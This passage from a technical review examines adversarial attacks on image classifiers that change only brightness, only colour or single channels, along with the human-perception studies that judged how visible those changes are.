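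The researchers suggest that the pattern may come from digital cameras, which typically have twice as many green sensors as red or blue ones, but they couldn't test this without raw image files. Doubling the penalty on green gradients slightly lowered accuracy with and without an attack.

A one-channel attack needs a larger budget, but this hardly matters against a standard model. In the same study, an attack on all channels at 1/255 reduced such a model's accuracy from 84% to zero. If each channel contributes equally to the effect, a blue-only attack would need about 3/255 to match it, and would change luma by at most 0.3/255. Against the adversarially trained model, the all-channel attack reduced accuracy from 77% on unaltered images to 72% at 1/255, 67% at 2/255 and 56% at 4/255. A one-channel attack at 4/255 should have about the same effect as an all-channel attack at 1.3/255, which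 would leave accuracy at roughly 71%. Matching the all-channel attack at 4/255 would require a one-channel budget of 12/255.

These estimates are for small changes and become less reliable as the budget grows, because the gradient changes as the image does. Clipping also increases the budget an attack needs, since a blue value of 10, common in yellow or dark objects, can fall by only 10 steps, and a blue value of 250 can rise by only 5. An attack that changes blue by 24 steps exceeds the usual limits of 8/255 and 16/255, so a model's published accuracy at those budgets doesn't cover it.

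### Attacks that favour some channels

*GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds the luma weights into an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts. For each possible change, the attack divides the drop in the network's confidence by an estimate of how visible the change would be, then picks the changes with the highest ratios. The estimate accounts for the background's brightness and texture, and multiplies the results for red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 respectively. Other things being equal, a change in green has to lower the network's confidence about five times as much as a change in blue to rank equally.

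The attack succeeded on all 1,000 images in its main test, whether the goal was a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. It has no ε limit and keeps adding changes until it succeeds, so the 100% success rate is less impressive than it would be under a fixed limit. In ten published CIFAR-10 examples, it altered one or two pixels per image, and the largest change in each image ranged from 2 to 247 steps.

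Liu and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate from 0 to 10 how much the altered CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals. Their attack got the lowest average score in all ten classes, below two other attacks that change individual pixels. Neither of those used channel weights, but they also differed from Liu's attack in how they handled brightness or texture. The study didn't include a version of the attack with equal channel weights, which would have shown how much the weights help.

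Other methods also allow larger changes in blue. One variant of the attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits changes to about 26 steps for red, 13 for green and 38 for blue, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) scales its hidden signals by channel. Both papers attribute this to the eye's lower sensitivity to blue.

In *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024) compared the channels directly, but measured only the effect on a network. Their attack brightens or darkens an image according to a fixed pattern and doesn't use the network's gradient. In a short supplementary experiment, they applied one pattern, strongest in one corner, to the red, green or blue channel of CIFAR-10 images, and then to each pair of channels. They report that changing red and blue together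 had a large effect on accuracy, but present the results only as curves.

Red and blue are also the pair with the smallest combined luma weight (0.413, against 0.701 for green and blue and 0.886 for red and green). Evidently, a perturbation doesn't have to change brightness the most to disturb a network the most. One possible explanation is that raising red and blue without green gives the whole picture a magenta cast, which is rare in training photographs.

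The changes were far larger than any usual budget. In the example image, the pattern adds about 175 steps at its brightest corner. Attacks of this kind are still weak for their size. Darkening all three channels by up to about 135 steps in the same pattern lowered the accuracy of the same type of network by only 9%. Jain and colleagues judged by eye that the objects in their pictures remained recognisable but didn't test viewers, so they did not measure visibility.

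### Could a single channel show a new object?

No published study appears to have tested whether people see recognisable content when an attack on a robust model is restricted to one channel, but the arithmetic and the properties of human vision suggest what to expect.

A perturbation confined to one channel would probably still form shapes similar to those of a perturbation that can change all three. If an attack takes only one step, the blue part of the perturbation is identical whether or not red and green may change too. Over many steps the two attacks diverge, but the restricted one still follows the features the network relies on. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a robust model's gradients tend to be largest along the edges in a photograph (a correlation of 0.57), while a standard model's tend to be largest in flat areas (−0.44). A one-channel attack on a robust model should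 therefore also make many of its changes along outlines.

Outlines depend on brightness and fine detail, which the blue channel conveys poorly. At 8/255, an attacker can draw a 16-step edge, which has a luma contrast of 9.4 steps in green alone, 4.8 in red and 1.8 in blue. Green therefore keeps well over half of the three-channel contrast and seems the best candidate for a one-channel change that people would recognise as an object. A green-only perturbation at 14/255 could match the luma contrast of a three-channel one at 8/255.

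For blue, 24 steps would raise the edge's height to only 5.5, and the eye would blur much of the colour difference along it. Whiskers, eyes and the edge of a wing would probably be hard to make out. Broad patches of blue or yellow should survive better, so a blue-only change might make snow look a little more like water, but it probably couldn't produce a convincing dog.

This expectation also depends on how large the picture appears. People usually view CIFAR-10 images enlarged, so each pixel is a visible square and a feature three pixels wide is no longer fine detail. The eye's poor resolution for blue would then hide much less than it does in a full-size photograph, and the perturbation would be hard to see mainly because of its low luma contrast.

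## What changes when an attack may alter only brightness or only colour?

An attack that alters only brightness can fool a standard model with a budget of about 1/255. An attack that alters only colour also works on most images and is harder for people to see, but it is a poor way to draw a new object. Without an RGB budget, an attacker can turn a red car green, which is a huge change in ℓ∞ terms even though the picture still shows a car. People often recognise such pictures as edited.

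### Splitting an RGB budget

JPEG and most video formats store luma (Y), the weighted sum of red, green and blue from the previous section, together with two chroma signals:

Cb = 128 − 0.169R − 0.331G + 0.5B

Cr = 128 + 0.5R − 0.419G − 0.081B

Cb is high for bluish pixels and Cr for reddish ones, and both are 128 for any grey. The weights in the Cb and Cr formulas each add up to zero, so changing red, green and blue by the same amount alters luma but not chroma.

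To change only the chroma, an attacker has to make the changes to red, green and blue cancel out in luma. Raising red and blue by 8 steps each adds 3.3 steps of luma, and lowering green by 5.6 steps removes them.

| Change in red, green and blue | Luma | Cb | Cr | Effect on the pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +8, +8, +8 | +8 | 0 | 0 | Lighter |
| +8, −5.6, +8 | 0 | +4.5 | +5.7 | More magenta |
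| +8, −2.5, −8 | 0 | −4.5 | +5.7 | More orange |

A brightness-only attack can use the full budget in every channel, while a colour-only attack can't move green by more than 5.6 steps, because red and blue together can't offset the change in brightness from a larger move.

How much each restriction weakens an attack depends on the network's gradients. If the gradients for red, green and blue are equally large at every pixel, the restricted attacks keep, to first order, the following shares of an unrestricted attack's effect at the same ε.

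| Gradients at each pixel | Brightness only | Colour only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sign in all three channels | 100% | 43% |
| Signs independent of one another | 50% | 67% |

Brightness is therefore the more efficient route only if the three gradients tend to agree.

### Ordinary attacks change luma most

Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, attacked 5,000 random ImageNet photographs on three standard networks and measured how far each channel moved. With the one-step attack at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale), the average distances for one network were 6.30 in Y (luma), 4.19 in Cb and 4.15 in Cr. Luma changed the most in all 5,000 images, while the distances for red, green and blue were nearly identical.

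The equal RGB distances are expected because the one-step attack moves almost every colour value by exactly ε. The RGB distances can't be in the same units as the YCbCr ones, however. For another network, quadrupling the budget raised the red, green and blue distances from 0.26 to about 1.01, but the luma distance only from 6.40 to 8.10. The conversion between the two colour systems is linear, so all four distances should have grown by about the same factor. Luma is also a weighted average of red, green and blue, so it can't move further than all three, yet its reported distance is much larger. Only comparisons between Y, Cb and Cr are safe, and even those may be slightly off if rounding or some other step distorted the numbers.

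Luma moved about 1.5 times as far as either chroma signal. If red, green and blue moved up or down independently, the ratio would be between 1.0 and 1.1. A correlation of about 0.3 between channels is enough to raise it to 1.5. At that correlation, any two channels move in the same direction at about two-thirds of pixels instead of half. A network that uses colour could therefore produce this result. With the same correlation and gradients of equal size, a brightness-only attack would keep about 65% of the unrestricted effect and a colour-only attack about 60%.

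Pestana and colleagues also tested brightness-only attacks. At each small step, they computed an ordinary RGB perturbation, kept its effect on luma and restored the original chroma. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one ResNet.

| Budget, in steps of 1/255 | One-step attack | Repeated, luma only | PGD | PGD, luma only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 70.5% | 81.6% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
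| 0.8 | 79.6% | 94.2% | 73.8% | 93.6% |
| 1.0 | 84.6% | 97.9% | 80.1% | 97.7% |
| 1.3 | 86.8% | 99.1% | 84.1% | 99.0% |
| 2.6 | 90.9% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% |

Removing the colour can't make a well-run attack stronger, even though these numbers seem to show that it does. Every brightness-only perturbation is also an ordinary RGB perturbation with the same ε, so the best RGB attack must do at least as well. The comparison is also uneven, because the luma version of the one-step attack takes many steps and the PGD baseline is unusually weak. Elsewhere in the same paper, PGD at 2.6 steps leaves a ResNet-50 with 0.0% accuracy on the same photographs. The experiment does establish that changing brightness alone is enough to fool a standard model at around 1/255.

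A year earlier, Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, weakened the colour part of a perturbation and then strengthened the attack until it worked again. This moved noise from colour into brightness and reduced the ℓ2 distance by 22% on average. In the best case, the distance fell by 41%, from 40.8 to 24.0. But their method also fades the perturbation towards the borders of the picture, and the fading alone had reduced the distance from 40.8 to 30.2.

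Removing the colour noise completely was never the best setting. For the one-step attack on one network, it raised the distance to 6.4, from 4.3 with the ordinary attack. Some colour change evidently helps the attacker, which fits the rough estimate of 65% and 60%.

### Moving colour without moving brightness

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) fooled networks without adding noise, by keeping each pixel's brightness and taking its colour from a nearby point in the same picture. Where a red car meets a grey road, some red may spread onto the road while the brightness edge stays in place. The attack uses the network's gradient to choose the point that supplies each pixel's colour. A stricter version keeps that point less than one pixel away horizontally and vertically.

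The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where any wrong answer counted as a success. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change in RGB that causes a wrong answer.

| Attack | Images that fooled the network | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour moved, any distance | 98.1% | 0.009 |
| Colour moved by less than a pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 |
| Colour and brightness moved together | 97.3% | 0.021 |
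| PGD | 100% | 0.118 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.006 |

The colour-only attack scores far better than PGD on LPIPS, but no better than Carlini–Wagner, which can change brightness freely. An attacker seeking the smallest change that fools a standard model may therefore gain little from leaving brightness unchanged.

The success rates also exclude 1,467 of the 10,000 test images because those images contained too little colour. If the attack had failed on all of them, its success rate over the whole test set would have been about 84%.

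Aydin and colleagues then gave 77 people unlimited time to judge whether two pictures were the same or one was slightly distorted. They answered "same" for 87.0% of identical pairs, 77.5% of pairs with a colour-shifted copy and 50.5% of pairs in which the attack had altered whole pixels. After the earlier correction for false alarms, people noticed about 11% of the colour shifts and 42% of the whole-pixel changes. The paper gives a total of 1,860 answers, but its percentages fit the 2,310 that 77 people would give on 30 pairs each. The test used only ten original photographs, so the percentages could easily change with other pictures.

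In a follow-up, *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*, Aydin and Temizel (2023) made the task harder by choosing which wrong class the attack had to produce for each of 1,000 photographs. They also tried the colour components of CIELAB, a colour space designed to match perceived differences. In the table, a high-confidence attack must put the chosen class well ahead of all others.

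| Attack | All three RGB channels | Cb and Cr | CIELAB colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any distance | 100% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Any distance, high confidence | 100% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Less than a pixel | 99.8% | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Less than a pixel, high confidence | 99.7% | 47.0% | 53.2% |

Changing only colour is usually enough to change the answer, but it reaches its limit sooner when the attacker's goal is more demanding. Most failures involved grey or almost uniformly coloured pictures, where the attack has no different colour to copy from a pixel's neighbours. JPEG compression adds to the difficulty because it often stores one chroma value for several neighbouring pixels.

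For the high-confidence attacks without a distance limit, the average LPIPS was 0.019 for Cb and Cr and 0.327 for RGB. This gap exaggerates the advantage of changing only colour, because Aydin and Temizel, to keep the comparison equal, switched off the smoothness penalty that normally stops the RGB attack from scrambling neighbouring pixels. The 2021 study had measured 0.021 for the RGB attack with the penalty on and no high-confidence requirement.

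A colour-only attack can also change brightness by accident. Suppose a light grey pixel with a value of 200 in every channel receives the colour of a red neighbour, with Cr 60 above neutral. Its red value would become 284, but a file can store at most 255, so clipping removes 29 steps of red and almost 9 steps of luma. Aydin and Temizel found visible artefacts of this kind along borders between red and grey.

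### Saturation is not independent of brightness

The HSV colour system describes each pixel by its hue, saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on S Channel of HSV Colorspace*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2023) adapted PGD to change only the saturation. They report a high success rate with small perturbations and good visual quality.

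This attack changes brightness as well as colour, so its success doesn't show what changing colour alone can do. Luma can change even when the value is fixed, because raising the saturation lowers every channel except the largest. A blue pixel of (100, 100, 200) might become (92, 92, 200), which lowers its luma by 7.1 steps, close to the maximum of 8 for a budget of 8/255. The same change lowers the luma of the equivalent red pixel by 5.6 steps and that of the green one by 3.3.

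Pestana and colleagues found that ordinary attacks mostly change brightness, while Aydin and colleagues tested whether changing colour alone could fool a model. Both results can hold because standard models are so easy to fool. Changing brightness has an advantage when the budget is tight or the attacker wants a confident wrong answer, but changing colour is better when a person will compare the picture with its original.

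Robust training at 8/255 doesn't stop the colour-shift attack either. Against a ResNet-50 trained with PGD, the colour shift succeeded 67% of the time and Carlini–Wagner 68%. But ε doesn't limit the shift, since colours can differ by a hundred steps across the border of a red car. The 67% therefore doesn't measure the network's robustness within its training budget.

### Measuring the change in perceived colour

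Instead of fixing brightness, an attacker can limit how different each pixel looks. CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for this. It describes two colours by lightness (L′), chroma in the sense of colourfulness (C′) and hue (H′), and combines the differences:

ΔE = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C) · (ΔH′/S_H) ]

The S terms adjust each difference for how sensitive people are to it in colours of that kind. S_C, for example, grows with colourfulness, so a given change in colourfulness counts for much less in a vivid green than in a grey. R_T corrects for an interaction between colourfulness and hue, mainly in blues. As a rough guide, people can just tell apart two large patches with a ΔE of about 1.

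Zhao and colleagues, who made the green and blue patches in the previous section, built two attacks that use this distance. PerC-C&W replaces the ℓ2 penalty in Carlini–Wagner with the total colour distance. PerC-AL alternates between two kinds of step. It pushes the image towards the wrong class whenever the network does not predict that class, and reduces the colour distance whenever it does.

All the attacks in the table made the network give a chosen wrong answer for each of 1,000 photographs. DDN is a faster relative of Carlini–Wagner. The last column gives the root-mean-square ΔE, which is the total colour distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels (89,401).

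| Attack | Largest change, in steps | ℓ2 norm | Total colour distance | ΔE per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated gradient sign | 1.6 | 2.51 | 318 | 1.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 0.92 | 114 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 7.6 | 0.82 | 112 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 15.6 | 1.22 | 68 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 17.0 | 1.13 | 57 | 0.19 |

The attack with the smallest ℓ∞ norm has the largest colour distance, because it changes nearly every pixel a little. PerC-AL changes at least one colour value by 17 steps in a typical picture, which exceeds even the 16/255 limit, but its colour distance is half that of DDN. The colour distances were 27 for PerC-AL and 47 for DDN when any wrong answer counted as a success, and rose to 115 and 238 when the wrong answer had to have high confidence.

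PerC-AL minimises the measure it was scored on, so it was bound to do well, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test viewers. Four of the five attacks average well below a ΔE of 1, so many people might not notice any of the four. But an attack with a low average can still change a few pixels conspicuously, and the threshold of 1 comes from flat patches rather than photographs.

### Recolouring the whole picture

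ReColorAdv, the attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, uses a single function to map every colour in a picture to a new one. If one pixel of a certain red becomes slightly orange, all pixels of that red do. The attack therefore can't add a shape to a wall of uniform colour, but it can make much larger changes before the picture looks noisy.

With a limit of about 26 steps per RGB value, the attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%. When the attack used CIELUV, a colour space built around perceived differences, accuracy fell to 3.0%. A network trained against PGD attacks at 8/255 kept 74.9% accuracy against the RGB version and 50.6% against the CIELUV version.

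The variant with separate limits for red, green and blue, mentioned in the previous section, halves the green limit and raises the blue one by half. In a shorter test, it was almost as effective as the attack with equal limits, leaving the standard network with 8.4% accuracy rather than 8.2%.

For the CIELUV version, the paper reports allowing up to 6 units of lightness and 3 of each colour component, because changes in brightness were usually less noticeable than changes in colour. This is an informal observation, as the paper gives no measurements for the comparison. Its scaling formula would give 12 units of colour rather than 3. The larger limit for lightness is compatible with the case for hiding changes in colour, because the patterns are different. People see fine brightness noise easily, but may take a slightly darker picture for a change in the light. A tint over a whole face is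 easier to spot than colour noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used an even simpler attack, which shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount. It tries up to 1,000 random shifts, starting with small changes in saturation, and needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7% and that of Mądry and colleagues' robust network from 87.3% to 8.4%. Adding colour-shifted images to a standard network's training raised its accuracy under the attack to 69.1%.

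A hue shift can turn a car's paint from red (200, 30, 30) to green (30, 200, 30). The paint's HSV value stays at 200, but its luma rises from 81 to 130. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 170 steps, more than 20 times the usual budget, yet the image still shows a car. By contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues found a perturbation of 8 steps that made a horse look like a dog. Hosseini and Poovendran attribute the fact that recolouring preserves meaning to "shape bias", psychologists' finding that people tend to name objects by shape rather than colour. They judged their altered images by eye and reported no test of whether other people still recognised the objects.

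Shifting every hue equally also produces purple grass and green skies. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, tried to avoid this by first using a separate network to divide the picture into regions. Their attack doesn't recolour people, keeps vegetation between green and yellow, and keeps sky and water between green and blue. Walls, curtains and other objects may take any colour. The attack works in CIELAB and leaves the lightness unchanged, adding one random colour shift to each region and allowing larger shifts as the search continues.

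cAdv, the recolouring attack by Bhattad and colleagues from the first section, also starts from the picture's lightness. It discards the colour and has a colourisation network paint it back in, guided by hints taken from the original. As Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues point out, badly chosen hints can distort the colours severely.

### Do the recoloured pictures look natural?

The rating study by Fazlija and colleagues, described earlier, included three colour attacks: the hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, which recolours regions using colours typical of similar objects in other photographs. A separate group of 61 to 74 participants rated the images from each attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

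| Attack | Share of images on which it succeeded | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The gaps between real and altered pictures are about 2 points or more, far above the study's equivalence margin of 0.2. The study used an equivalence test because a non-significant result in an ordinary significance test can't establish that two groups look alike, since the sample may just have been too small.

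The hue shift, the crudest of the three attacks, got the best rating, but people rated only images on which an attack had succeeded. The hue shift succeeded on a seventh of the images it was tried on, perhaps those where a mild shift was enough, and Fazlija and colleagues describe its changes as subtle and greyish. Natural Color Fool succeeded on almost all of its images, with much stronger colours. A fairer comparison would use the same photographs for every attack.

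The original papers contain little evidence against these ratings. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the hue-shift paper didn't evaluate image quality, and *ColorFool* relied on automatic measures. The more favourable test of cAdv by Bhattad and colleagues, described in the first section, had a three-second limit and used a standard model. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that attacks needed stronger changes to fool the robust model in their own study, or that earlier papers had shown favourable examples.

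Their participants were also unusually alert to edits. Before rating anything, they read that people sometimes edit pictures by changing the colours in one area, and practised spotting such edits. Half of the pictures they then rated were altered. Readers of a news site, who aren't looking for edits, might not notice that a blue umbrella had been changed to yellow.

Automatic quality scores agreed poorly with human ratings in the same study. Natural Color Fool ranked first on a combination of eight such scores but last in the human ratings. Even the best measure for comparing single images rarely reached a correlation of 0.3 with those ratings. This weakens the claims that PerC and ReColorAdv are imperceptible, which rest on automatic measures and their developers' own viewing. It doesn't refute those claims, because the study tested neither attack. It also didn't test *ColorFool* or the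 chroma shift, which has its own evidence from human viewers.

### What brightness and colour can each depict

Most of what a picture shows is still visible in black and white. When Aydin and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 images to grey, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 86.3%. On the larger photographs it fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Part of that loss may come from the network's unfamiliarity with grey images, because a different CIFAR-10 network in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, trained on grey images, reached 88.3%, against 92.2% for the same design in colour. Converting pictures to grey is a poor defence against ReColorAdv, which also changes brightness and still reduced the grey network's accuracy to 4.1%.

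A brightness-only perturbation at 8/255 can draw or erase an edge of 16 luma steps, just as an unrestricted one can. Ears, legs, whiskers and the outline of a wing depend on such edges, so a brightness-only attack on a robust model would probably keep most of its ability to suggest a new animal. It couldn't make grey water blue, or turn brown fur white without also making it lighter.

A colour-only perturbation has the opposite limits. It can put a pinkish patch next to a greenish one, differing by 16 steps in red and blue and 11 in green, but the border has no luma contrast, and people see fine detail poorly in colour alone. Apart from clipping, the perturbation also leaves every brightness edge of the original in place, so an attacker who wanted a horse to look like a dog would have to do it with a complete black-and-white picture of the horse still visible.

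Colour matters more when shape alone doesn't identify the object, as with lemons and limes, ripe and unripe tomatoes, or bird species that differ mainly in plumage. But the usual budgets are small compared with these colour differences. A lemon might have an RGB colour of (240, 220, 60) and a lime (130, 190, 50), a difference of 110 steps in red. A perturbation of 8/255 covers less than a tenth of that distance, so it could change which fruit the image appears to show only if the fruit's colour was already between yellow and green. Applied to a whole photograph, the same change would more likely suggest warmer light or a different camera.

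A small colour change could still bias a forced choice like the one Veerabadran and colleagues used. Someone asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat might well respond to a faint patch of orange. Viewers in the colour studies here judged whether pictures looked altered or matched their originals, not what the pictures showed. Testing that would require viewers to describe in their own words what they see after three attacks on one robust network at the same ε: one restricted to brightness, one restricted to colour and one unrestricted.
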